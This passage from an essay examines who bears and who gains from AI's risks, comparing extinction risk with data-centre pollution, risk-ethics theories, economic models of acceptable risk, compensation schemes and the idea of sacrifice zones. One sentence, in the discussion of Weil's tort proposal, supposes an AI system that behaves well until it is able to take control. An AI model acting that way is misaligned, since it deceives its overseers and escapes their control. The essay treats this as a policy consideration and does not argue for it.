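But adding the risks into a single number would be a mistake. The polluting plant described earlier causes 50 extra cancers per million people among its neighbours and 5 per million in the rest of the county. A 5% chance of extinction is 50,000 expected deaths per million. Adding it to both figures gives 50,050 and 50,005, so a tenfold disparity shrinks to a difference of about 0.1%. The neighbours would seem to have no complaint, simply because everyone faced an additional danger.

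The two burdens also have different remedies. Powering Colossus 2 entirely with clean energy would improve the air for its neighbours without making xAI's models safer, and making Grok perfectly safe would not stop the turbines from polluting. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the local harms, but the developer may train the same model elsewhere. Widespread refusals might slow AI development by making electricity harder to get, though this is speculative. Local voters would then be deciding a global question for mostly local reasons.

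The better reason to consider both local pollution and catastrophic risk is that the risk affects whether the pollution is justified. Mayo asked the permit board to approve the turbines partly because they would power "the next era of AI innovation in America". If that is a reason for people in Southaven to put up with pollution, the chance that this innovation leads to a catastrophe is a reason against asking them to, even though it doesn't make the air any dirtier.

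Some critics of the extinction debate worry instead that talk of a future catastrophe distracts people from harms like these. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Every group was considerably more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

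These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. They are weaker evidence about pollution near data centres, because the immediate harms they covered were mostly things like bias and job losses. They also measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines. A legislature with limited time or a regulator with a limited budget could still neglect Southaven while working on extinction risk, even if voters cared about both.

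## Who gains from AI and whether the gains can justify the risk

xAI defended its power plant partly by pointing to what its AI would do for the country, and people who want to build more capable AI often defend the risk of catastrophe in a similar way. If AI brings people enough in return, perhaps they can fairly be asked to live with a danger they did not choose. This defence brings back a comparison that extinction seemed to rule out. An extinction would kill everyone, but the AI that might cause it will not benefit everyone equally.

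### The same risk for unequal gains

Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise earns an investor $50 million and a farmer in Malawi $50. Both bear the same risk, but the farmer's ratio of risk to benefit is a million times higher. Keeney's measure of fair risk doesn't capture this difference, because he compared people's risks only when their benefits were equal. People near Afton had a similar complaint, that they got the landfill while most of the newly clean roadsides were in other counties.

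Counting in dollars exaggerates the gap, since $50 does far more for the farmer than for the investor. Economists often assume that multiplying anyone's income by the same number does them the same amount of good (logarithmic utility). On that assumption, going from $500 a year to $1,000 is worth as much to the farmer as going from $5 million to $10 million is to the investor. The disparity therefore depends heavily on whether we measure gains in dollars or in percentages.

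The ratio of risk to benefit is also flawed because it is infinite for anyone who gains nothing, whether the risk is 5% or one in a billion. A government could make the ratios more equal by confiscating the investor's $50 million and destroying it, but this would be levelling down again and would do nothing for the farmer. The complaint makes more sense as a demand for a larger share of the benefits, and its strength depends on who is getting them.

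### Who has gained so far

A small number of shareholders own the leading companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its charitable foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Anyone with savings can buy Microsoft shares, but according to Federal Reserve figures, the richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of all shares held by American households, and the poorer half own about 1%. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, more than three times what it was a year earlier. The company was still spending more than it earned, so its owners gained mainly from the rising value of their shares.

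Revenue is a poor guide to who benefits, though, because most people who use chatbots pay nothing. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it was worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, many times what the leading companies earned from it in the United States. Similarly, William Nordhaus estimated earlier that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created.

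Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 2% of the gains from their innovations is the best evidence against the view that a few people will take nearly all the gain from AI. But those innovators mostly sold things to people who had jobs. If AI replaces a large part of human work, its owners could receive much of the income that now goes to wages, and 2% would be a bad forecast of their share.

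More than a billion people have used AI tools, but use is much more common in rich countries. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in January 2026 that about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used them, compared with 14% in the Global South, and that the gap was growing. Some poorer countries could also lose income if rich companies use AI to do work they now send abroad.

There is little sign yet that AI has raised wages. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to their employment records and ruled out average effects on earnings larger than 1% in either direction. Their data end in 2024, before the most capable AI agents were released. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that employment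 of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other jobs.

The largest expected gains are medical, and some of the early ones are free. Google DeepMind has published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which a laboratory in Nairobi can use as easily as one in Boston. But medicines have often been slow to reach poor countries. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in 1996. By the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the roughly 4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed it were receiving it.

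Experts take the distribution of AI's benefits seriously as a risk in itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The 272 participants considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030, including "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits".

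| | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | Highest-ranked risk on each measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity, out of 5 | 3.47 (fourth) | 3.49 (three risks tied) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm if practices stay as they are | 18% | 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) |
| Chance with pragmatic precautions | 11% | 12% (three risks tied) |
| Experts naming it among their top three concerns | 23.5% (second) | 26.8% (weapons and cyberattacks) |

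The exact rank means little because the top severity scores are almost the same. The category also combines worries as different as a dictator with an army of AI systems and shareholders getting too much of the profit. "Catastrophic" meant either a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths, so the 18% is not an estimate of how likely unfair sharing is to kill people.

### Why sharing the danger is not enough

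Developers can reply that they aren't passing the danger to anyone else, because they and their families would die too. Like the farmers in Beck's boomerang effect, they would suffer from what they produced.

The legal scholar George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) offers a way to test replies like this. Fletcher argued that people should accept the risks they all impose on each other, such as those of ordinary driving, without compensation. But someone who creates a nonreciprocal risk, one greater in degree and different in kind from any the victim imposes in return, should normally pay for the harm. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so their risks are reciprocal. A plane passing over a house creates a nonreciprocal risk, because the people below do nothing to endanger the plane.

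The pilot of that plane is more likely to die in a crash than anyone on the ground, yet Fletcher still counts the risk to the householders as nonreciprocal. In his account, reciprocity depends on who creates risks for whom, so the pilot's own exposure doesn't change the classification.

Frontier developers both create the risk and are exposed to it. They endanger each other, like two planes sharing the same airspace, so one developer would have a weak complaint against another. A resident of Afton creates no comparable risk for any of them. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot adds to the danger, but only about as much as an airline passenger adds to the danger of a plane hitting a house.

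Fletcher accepted some excuses, such as that a person could not have known about the risk. That excuse does not cover a developer whose chief executive has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

Slavny (2024) argues in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* that Fletcher's principle has no convincing moral basis, and that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and how the activity's benefits are distributed. His criticism has limited effect in the case of AI, because developers can avoid the risk by not training a model, while nobody else can escape an extinction. The distribution of benefits is more open to argument, because ordinary users get some benefit from free chatbots.

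A more serious limitation of Fletcher's principle here is that it determines who pays after an accident. In one of his leading cases, a man's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and he had to pay even though building the reservoir was lawful. Such a rule allows the activity and requires compensation for the harm afterwards, but compensation would be impossible after an extinction.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asked when anyone may impose a risk on others. He began with a right not to be put at risk, which good enough reasons can override. He did not think that total benefits exceeding total risks was a good enough reason. A polluting factory in Sweden might bring the country more benefit than risk overall, even though its neighbours breathe all the pollution and get little of the money. But requiring each risk to benefit the person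 who bears it would be too strict. It would ban nearly all driving, because other people's car journeys are mostly of no use to you.

Hansson's solution was for people to exchange risks. You accept a small risk from a factory whose product you don't use, and someone who uses it accepts a small risk from a factory that supplies you. But he saw that an exchange can leave everyone better off and still be unfair. In his example, an upper class lives in safety while a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So his final rule permits a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

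A defender of AI could accept that rule. The farmer in Malawi may never use a chatbot but might one day take a malaria drug that AI helped to design, and Hansson allows for such indirect exchanges. On present evidence, though, the system looks more like his two-class society, with large gains for shareholders and well-paid users and small or uncertain ones for many others. Hansson left "equitable" for others to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an equitable system might also have to make up for inequalities caused by disease and disability. For AI, that could mean getting new treatments to the sickest people, regardless of what they can pay.

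Saeri and colleagues' experts also saw a mismatch between who is most at risk from AI and who controls the risks. They rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They rated developers of general-purpose AI as moderately to highly vulnerable, so developers also have something to lose, but less than other people do on most risks. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to these developers, governments and regulators.

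### How much risk a gain is worth

Some simple mathematics shows how much risk a person might rationally accept for a higher income. Let death have a value of zero and let a year of life at someone's present income have a value of *v*. With logarithmic utility, multiplying that income by *g* raises the value of a year to *v* + ln *g*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If AI kills the person with probability *p* and otherwise makes the higher income permanent, the gamble is worth taking as long as (1 − *p*)(*v* + ln *g*) is at least *v*. The most risk the person should accept is therefore

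*p* = ln *g* / (*v* + ln *g*).

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. So *v* is 6 for the average American. For someone who consumes a tenth as much, it is 6 − ln 10, or about 3.7.

The last column of the table replaces logarithmic utility with bounded utility, in which extra income adds less and less to well-being, which can never pass a ceiling. In this version, a year at *c* times the average American income is worth 7 − 1/*c*.

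| Present income | Income after AI | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic | Highest acceptable risk, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| US average | Ten times higher | 28% | 13% |
| US average | A fifth higher | 3% | 3% |
| Half the US average | Ten times higher | 30% | 26% |
| Half the US average | A fifth higher | 3% | 6% |
| A tenth of the US average | Ten times higher | 38% | No sensible answer |
| A tenth of the US average | A fifth higher | Under 5% | No sensible answer |

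If the actual risk is 10% and utility is logarithmic, an American who expects a tenfold rise should welcome the gamble, while a poorer person who expects a rise of a fifth should reject it, even though both face the same chance of death. This difference is a better response to the claim that developers are exposed too than doubting their sincerity. A founder may sincerely think the gamble is worth taking, and be right about their own case, but that gives the poorer person no reason to accept it.

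The poorer person would accept more risk than the American if both expected the same percentage gain, so they disagree only because of how the gains are shared. An unequal distribution can turn a gamble that everyone would have accepted into one that many people should refuse.

Jones's models leave out this inequality, because everyone in them gets the same growth. In the first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and adds a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. With logarithmic utility, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies incomes by 55 but carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, it is best not to run the AI at all. With bounded utility and the 1% yearly risk, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when incomes are 57% higher and the total risk is 4%.

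The second model has a single risk at the start and compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. Logarithmic utility again allows a risk of about 35%, but bounded utility allows only 4.9%. That is lower than the 13% in the table because people in Jones's model would get richer even without AI and would have to wait for the extra growth. Even infinite income would raise the limit only to about 7%, since well-being has a ceiling. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Longer life and extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units", and the value of extra life falls more slowly than the value of extra consumption.

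Both models count future generations but give less weight to later years. In the second model, giving the future more weight lowers the limit if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, it can raise the limit above 90%, because later generations would live longer too. Jones's method, like the plain utilitarian formula described earlier, gives no extra weight to avoiding catastrophe, and he notes that many people would be more cautious about extinction.

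### Whether poor people's readiness to take risks counts

Jones notes that people on low incomes would be more willing to risk their lives for a much higher standard of living. This doesn't necessarily mean that the poor have the most to gain from fast AI development, or that safety is a luxury the rich want to impose on them.

Environmental justice groups have heard this argument before. In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo arguing that polluting industries should move to the countries with the lowest wages, because people there lose less in earnings when they fall ill or die early. Its defenders later said it was ironic. The memo's conclusion follows if a life is worth what the person can earn, and most readers took that as a reason to reject the premise.

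The bounded column in the table shows how badly this sort of formula can go wrong. At a tenth of the average American income, a year of life comes out as 7 − 10, or −3, which means the person would be better off dead. The formula gives a negative value to any life lived on less than about $5,700 a year. Much of the world's population lives on less than that, and hardly any of them would agree that they would be better off dead. Economists fitted the curve to what Americans do, so we can learn very little from it about the value of a Malawian farmer's life.

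Logarithmic utility avoids that absurdity for all but the very poorest, but it doesn't remove the moral objection. A man who takes a dangerous job because his children are hungry may be choosing sensibly, but his employer can't cite their hunger as proof that the job is safe enough. If his poverty is unjust, using it to justify the danger adds to the injustice. A cash payment could also raise his income without risking everyone's life, and gambling on AI looks much worse compared with that payment than with doing nothing.

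Poor people's willingness to accept the risk deserves some weight. Some would choose a risky future over continued poverty, and a rich campaigner who overruled them in the name of safety would also be deciding for them. But the model only predicts what they would want if they got the gains. It is not evidence that anyone has asked them or promised them anything.

### Old age, illness and the case for speed

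How much a person stands to gain from AI depends on their health and age as much as their income. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them.

In his simplest calculation, people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years averages 42 years.

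Once Bostrom allows for safety research that makes AI less dangerous over time, the best strategy in many of his models is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk, and he says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

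The right time to introduce advanced AI differs from person to person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting ten years would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. A 20-year-old has about a 1% chance of dying of something else during those years, and an 80-year-old about 55%. Waiting therefore raises the 20-year-old's chance of living to benefit from AI from 80% to 89%, but cuts the 80-year-old's from 80% to 41%. A young person with a fatal illness is in a similar position to the 80-year-old.

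People have different interests even when a risk would kill everyone alike, though those interests vary more by age and health than by race or district. Bostrom argues that the poor should also prefer faster AI development because they have less to lose and more to gain. He also argues that they have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. The case for speed becomes stronger if policy gives extra weight to the worst-off, as prioritarians think it should.

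The argument about the sick and the old is hard to answer on its own terms. A delay that saves a 20-year-old may take away a cancer patient's only chance of survival, and people who call for a pause should say so. The argument about the poor is weaker, because it assumes that they will get the treatment. Bostrom treats the question of who profits as outside the scope of his paper. If a successful launch added only 20 years to someone's life, the 97% would fall to 33%, and for someone who never got the treatment or any other benefit, it would fall to zero. The experience with HIV drugs suggests that many poor people would wait longest for the treatment, even though developing AI had put their lives at risk too.

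The calculation also leaves out bad futures that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship. And because it averages years of life, it would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. Risking extinction is less unfair, since each person has the same chance of living, but the example shows that a higher average can't justify a policy by itself.

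Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts years of good life and pays little attention to what people want. Many people care about generations not yet born. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but a plausible one. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

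### Paying people for the risk

If the problem is that a few people take most of the gains from AI, the natural remedy is to share them. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output. A company that never made such profits would owe nothing, so the promise should be cheap to make early on.

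Companies can change promises of this kind as large profits become more likely. OpenAI at first capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave the non-profit ordinary shares instead.

A public fund would be harder for a company to revise. Alaska has invested part of its oil income since the 1970s, and in 2025 its fund paid each eligible resident $1,000. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a similar fund for all American adults, into which large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. That would answer an American's complaint about the ratio of risk to benefit but not the Malawian farmer's, because the farmer would also face the risk but receive nothing from the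 fund.

Even a worldwide fund would probably pay too little to compensate people for a 5% risk. One per cent of world output is about $1.2 trillion a year, or around $150 per person. Under the logarithmic formula, an extra $150 a year would compensate the average American for a risk of about 0.06%, and someone with a tenth of that income for about 1%. Lower prices and better medicine could be worth much more than these payments.

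The windfall clause would pay people only if AI development succeeded, so it is closer to a share of the profits than to compensation for harm. Compensation for the risk itself would have to come in advance, because extinction would leave nobody to pay.

Jones's figures imply that Americans value a life at about $10 million when the risks are small. At that rate, compensating people for a 5% chance of death would cost $500,000 per person, or about $170 trillion for the United States alone, which is more than the world produces in a year. People would probably demand even more for a risk that large. At LeCun's ceiling of 0.01%, compensation would be $1,000 per person, which a rich industry could conceivably pay.

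In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. These are risks of harm so large that no company or insurer could cover it. Ordinary liability gives a developer little reason to prevent such harm, since a bankrupt company pays no more for killing a billion people than for killing a million. Weil would have courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become much worse.

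Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of uninsurable harm, an expected cost of $1 billion. Suppose it also has a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. If a court adds $100 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer faces the full $1 billion expected cost in advance. Few companies could pay $100 billion, so Weil would also require them to carry insurance, and insurers would have their own reasons to check the system's safety.

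Weil's scheme is a promising way to deal with dangers that give some warning. It would do little about an AI system that behaved well until it was able to take control, because there might be no smaller accident to bring to court. The extra damages would usually go to the person who sued, and everyone else who had been at risk would get nothing. The scheme is therefore better at discouraging developers from taking risks than at compensating the people exposed to them.

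If a company could pay everyone the right amount in advance, whether that was enough would depend on what people are entitled to refuse. Most people accept that a government can force someone to sell a field for a new road at a fair price, because the money can buy another field. Few would accept it forcing someone to sell a kidney at any price. Imposing a risk of death on people and their children is more like taking a kidney than taking a field. Payment can make the exchange less one-sided, but the exchange also requires consent, and people do not give consent by cashing a $150 cheque from a fund they never voted on.

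## Whether the whole world can be a sacrifice zone

Environmental justice groups use the term "sacrifice zone" for a place whose people have to bear severe environmental harm for the benefit of others. Some writers now apply it to the whole planet. The term has always depended on a contrast between places, which extinction would erase, so it seems a poor fit for extinction from AI, even though a few companies stand to gain from systems that could kill everyone.

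### From cattle pens to coalfields

The first sacrifice areas were for livestock. As Ryan Juskus explains in *Sacrifice Zone*, ranchers in states such as Colorado and Wyoming were fencing off small areas around feeding pens by the early 1970s. The animals trampled the ground there instead of the rest of the pasture.

After the oil embargo of 1973, the United States looked to the West for more coal. A 1974 National Research Council study examined whether land could recover from strip mining, and one option it considered was "National Sacrifice Areas (Abandon the Spoils)". That option was very likely to succeed because it involved no attempt to restore the land. Ranchers, environmentalists and Indigenous groups in the region used the phrase to oppose the plan.

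A rancher who gave up a corner of his land bore the loss and got the benefit. Under the coal plan, land in the West would be ruined, while much of the energy would go to people on the coasts.

Sources disagree about where the term "sacrifice zone" came from. Boyd and Orellana (2022), in *The right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment*, trace it to the Cold War and to areas that nuclear tests made uninhabitable. San Antonio Current's *Poor minorities magnets for industrial sacrifice zones* attributes it to US officials in the 1980s, as a phrase for land ruined by uranium mining and weapons production. Dunlap (2026), in *Love the State, but Hate (Neo)Colonialism*, traces the idea to Russell Means, a leader of the American Indian Movement. The coal study is the firmest evidence because it is dated and contains the phrase. Ipsen and McMillan Lequieu (2024), in *From rationalized exploitation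 to supra sacrifice zones*, also start with a government report on energy, then follow the term to campaigns against nuclear waste near Native American reservations, to polluted neighbourhoods, and recently to exploited labour and climate change.

The journalist Steve Lerner's 2010 book *Sacrifice Zones* describes polluted neighbourhoods he calls "fenceline communities", where homes stand right beside factories or military bases. In 2022 David Boyd, then the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and the environment, and Marcos Orellana, his counterpart for toxic substances, brought the term "sacrifice zones" to the United Nations. Their examples include Kabwe in Zambia, where 95% of children have raised levels of lead in their blood, and a parish in Louisiana where the air in 2020 held 8,000 times the acceptable level of chloroprene, which causes cancer. Boyd and Orellana accept that all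 humans are exposed to toxic chemicals, but they use the term only for places where the exposure is extreme.

### Five conditions

Researchers complain that the term is still vague. *At the Mercy of the Giants* (2026), a study of mining in Zambia, finds that one recent variant, the "green sacrifice zone", where people suffer for the sake of clean energy, lacks conceptual clarity. Cobs-Muñoz and Westerholt, in *Proposing critical realism and second-generation environmental justice for advancing sacrifice zone analysis*, suggest a procedure for identifying sacrifice zones. Researchers start with places that local activists have flagged and look for violations of rights, such as those to health and clean water. They then measure the damage and trace it to its local sources.

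Most descriptions share five conditions, even where the writers don't list them:

1. The place has a boundary, and life is safer on the other side of it.
2. People with power treat the residents as expendable.
3. Most of the benefits go to people elsewhere.
4. Someone chose this arrangement or knowingly let it continue.
5. The residents are already suffering severe harm.

Quintero-Puchuncaví in Chile is a clear example of a sacrifice zone. Its residents live beside more than 15 industrial businesses, including a copper smelter and coal-fired power stations that supply people far away. Air pollution made hundreds of schoolchildren ill in 2018. Chile's Supreme Court held that the pollution violated residents' rights and ordered the government to act.

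### Where extinction risk falls short

Extinction risk from AI does not meet the condition that a sacrifice zone has a boundary, because no distance from a data centre would lower anyone's chance of dying in an extinction. Thomas, Joseph and Crow‐Miller (2026), in *Respatializing Toxic Harm*, would say that no sacrifice zone has a real boundary, because pollutants seep, leak and drift. They think the term should be dropped, since it suggests that people outside the zone are safe. They are right that pollutants leak, but people who live 50 miles from a smelter are still safer from its pollution than people who live next to it.

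Extinction also fails the condition about present harm, both before and after it happens. A defender of the wider use could reply that pollution works through chances too, since nearly all the neighbours of the polluting plant described earlier will never get cancer from it. But those neighbours already breathe the plant's pollution, and Kabwe's children already have lead in their blood, while the chance of extinction has left nothing in anyone's body. If extinction did happen, the harm would be as severe as possible, but no residents would be left to live with it.

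It is debatable whether AI developers treat people as expendable. Some of their leaders have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more and kept building, which suggests they accept that other people may die as a result. But they are risking their own families too. Treating people as expendable usually means ranking them below others, as when a member of the House of Lords recommended fracking in north-east England in 2013 because the area was "uninhabited and desolate". A man who drives drunk with his children in the car is reckless, but he doesn't think they matter less than he does. "Reckless" may also be the better word for a developer who risks everyone's life, including his own.

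Extinction risk comes closest to meeting the condition about a decision. Frontier developers choose to train their systems, and governments that know about the danger allow it. A developer may say that a rival would build the same system anyway, which could spread the blame more widely. But Cobs-Muñoz and Westerholt count policies that create sacrifice zones by omission as well as by action, so a government that could restrain all the rivals and didn't would still meet the condition.

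AI's other harms may already have created sacrifice zones, since the neighbourhoods around xAI's gas turbines plausibly meet all five conditions. A catastrophe with survivors could create new ones if it ruined some places while people elsewhere kept the benefits of AI, but we can only guess where.

### Fallout on everyone, and on Rongelap

Open-air nuclear testing is the closest historical case, because it exposed everyone to a small dose of radiation and a few communities to a very large one. Larson (2026) reports in *They poisoned us* that countries tested more than 2,400 nuclear devices between 1945 and 2017. An anthropologist told AFP that everyone alive today has radioactive isotopes in their bones from the atmospheric tests.

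The average person's dose from this fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.1 millisieverts, around a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources in a year. Some people in the Marshall Islands received far more. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers expected. Fallout came down like snow on Rongelap, more than 100 miles away, and the US Navy took about two days to evacuate the islanders. By then the islanders had received roughly 1,600 millisieverts, more than 10,000 times the average person's dose in 1963.

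Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* estimates worldwide cancer deaths from the testing. In *US testing at the Nevada Test Site*, Makhijani (2022) cites a National Cancer Institute study of Americans. For the Marshall Islands, the table uses *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks from Exposure to Regional Radioactive Fallout in the Marshall Islands*, a 2010 study by Charles Land and colleagues at the same institute.

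| Population | Estimated harm from fallout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The world | At least 2 million cancer deaths over time | Norwegian People's Aid |
| United States | 22,000 cancers, including 11,000 deaths | Makhijani |
| Marshall Islands, about 25,000 people | About 170 cancers | Land and colleagues |
| Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, 82 people | 55% of the group's lifetime cancers | Land and colleagues |

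The first two rows don't fit together well. Americans made up about 6% of the world's population, so 11,000 deaths among them would suggest fewer than 200,000 worldwide. Much of the gap probably comes from the time span each estimate covers, because the tests produced radioactive carbon that will remain in the environment for thousands of years. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov included those later deaths in 1958 when he estimated that each megaton would eventually kill about 10,000 people. Countries had exploded 545 megatons by the time atmospheric testing ended in 1980, according to Burkart, Kellerer and colleagues in *Health Effects*. At Sakharov's rate, that would mean about 5.5 million deaths.

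Even by cautious estimates, fallout did far more total harm to the whole world than to the Marshall Islands, but far less harm to each person. Two million deaths among the 3.2 billion people alive in 1963 would be about 600 per million, and fewer if we count the later generations who share the risk. On Rongelap, fallout may account for more than half of the cancers the exposed group will ever have.

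Cancer is only part of the harm the tests did to the Marshallese. Makhijani (2025), in *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands*, covers other illnesses, the damage to the people of Bikini, Enewetak and Rongelap, and the Runit Dome, a concrete cap over radioactive soil and debris. Boyd and Orellana add that the Soviet Union carried out 456 test explosions near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, where the people were poor and nobody had told them about the tests.

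Boyd and Orellana list both test regions as sacrifice zones but not the rest of the world, although fallout harmed people there too. If fallout that reached everyone's bones did not make the planet a sacrifice zone, there is even less reason to call it one because of a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

### What the 1963 test ban did for each group

Burkart and colleagues recount that fallout became a major public concern in the early 1960s. This concern helped bring about the treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty greatly benefited the world as a whole, and the average annual dose from fallout has dropped by about 95% since then.

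The treaty did less for the people who had received the most fallout. It came too late for the Marshall Islands, where American tests had stopped in 1958, and it did not require the United States to clean up or pay compensation. The people of Rongelap had gone home in 1957, but left again in 1985 because they feared the contamination. The treaty helped people near Semipalatinsk by ending open-air explosions, but the Soviet Union kept testing underground there until 1989. France didn't sign, and in 1966 it began atmospheric tests in Polynesia, which exposed new communities.

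One treaty can't prove a general rule, but it shows how a remedy for a shared danger can leave the worst local damage unaddressed. The public in the testing countries wanted to keep fallout out of their own children's milk and bones, and most of the political pressure ended once they had that.

Fallout differs from extinction risk because everyone's share of it was real but small. The first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, is a closer parallel because physicists on the project had considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, though they had calculated that it couldn't. Its fallout landed on ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning. Although the scientists had worried about the whole planet, only New Mexico has a claim to be a sacrifice zone because of the test.

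### Klein's case for putting everyone in the zone

The Canadian writer Naomi Klein argued in *This Changes Everything* (2014) that "we are all in the sacrifice zone now", partly because climate change would spare nobody. She also argued that fossil fuel companies had broken an unspoken bargain, under which comfortable people in North America and Europe ignored the sacrifice zones as long as these were poor, remote and out of sight. Then fracking, pipelines and oil trains reached their own neighbourhoods. More than 15 million Americans were living within a mile of a well drilled since 2000. Even Rex Tillerson, the chief executive of Exxon, joined a lawsuit over fracking-related activity near his $5 million home.

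Part of her argument is tactical. In 2011, after companies planned to frack in the part of southern France that includes Saint-Tropez, France became the first country to ban fracking nationwide. Influential people had felt threatened, and the ban protected everyone in the country. But companies can sometimes move the danger somewhere else. When campaigners in Montana and Idaho kept giant loads of oil equipment off a scenic highway, the companies sent them through eastern Oregon. The risk of human extinction can't be moved elsewhere, so the tactical case for telling powerful people that they are in danger is stronger for AI than for oil.

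In UN Geneva's *Do more for environment or risk planet becoming ‘human sacrifice zone’* (2022), a group of UN experts that included Boyd and Orellana warned that the whole planet could become a sacrifice zone, stopping short of Klein's claim that it already was one. Only months earlier, Boyd and Orellana's own report had used the term for specific places.

Klein also conceded that the harm was still uneven, and that marginalised people were far more likely to live next to a refinery or downstream from a mine. She quoted the lawyer Deeohn Ferris, who said that everyone is in the same sinking boat but people of colour are closest to the hole. The image suits climate change and a catastrophe with survivors. It fits extinction less well, because everyone in the boat drowns and being closest to the hole could at most mean dying sooner.

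### If everyone is in the zone

The main objection to Klein's wording is that a term for people who have been singled out stops identifying them if it covers everyone. Juskus defines sacrifice zones by contrast with the "green zones" or "abundance zones" that stay pleasant because the harm goes elsewhere, and a planet-wide sacrifice zone would have no such counterpart.

The loss would be practical as well as verbal. If a government set up a $1 billion fund to clean up ten sacrifice zones, each could get $100 million. If the whole planet counted as a sacrifice zone, an equal share would be about 12 cents per person. Cobs-Muñoz and Westerholt note that governments and companies already avoid recognising sacrifice zones because doing so could make them liable. A definition that includes everybody would make liability easier to avoid, since officials could accept it without owing anything to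 Kabwe in particular.

Klein could answer that the phrase is a rallying cry and that nobody will use it to allocate money. But the people of Wyoming made the original phrase a rallying cry because it described something specific about them. People who object to a risk of extinction also don't need the phrase, because they can make a noncomparative complaint without claiming to live somewhere like Rongelap.

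### Present people and future beneficiaries

The best argument for calling the whole world a sacrifice zone draws the zone's boundary in time rather than space. Everyone alive today would be inside it, and the beneficiaries would be later generations who inherit the wealth and medicine that AI makes possible. The United States has asked people to give something up for such a large and distant group before. In February 1946, an American officer asked the 167 people of Bikini to leave their atoll so that the United States could test bombs "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars".

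The comparison with Bikini fails because extinction from AI and a benefit to later generations can't both happen. The Bikini islanders lost their home while other people were meant to enjoy the peace. But if AI kills everyone, there are no later generations to benefit, so nobody gains from the deaths. Present people would be giving up some of their safety, which makes them more like passengers on an experimental aircraft than like the islanders.

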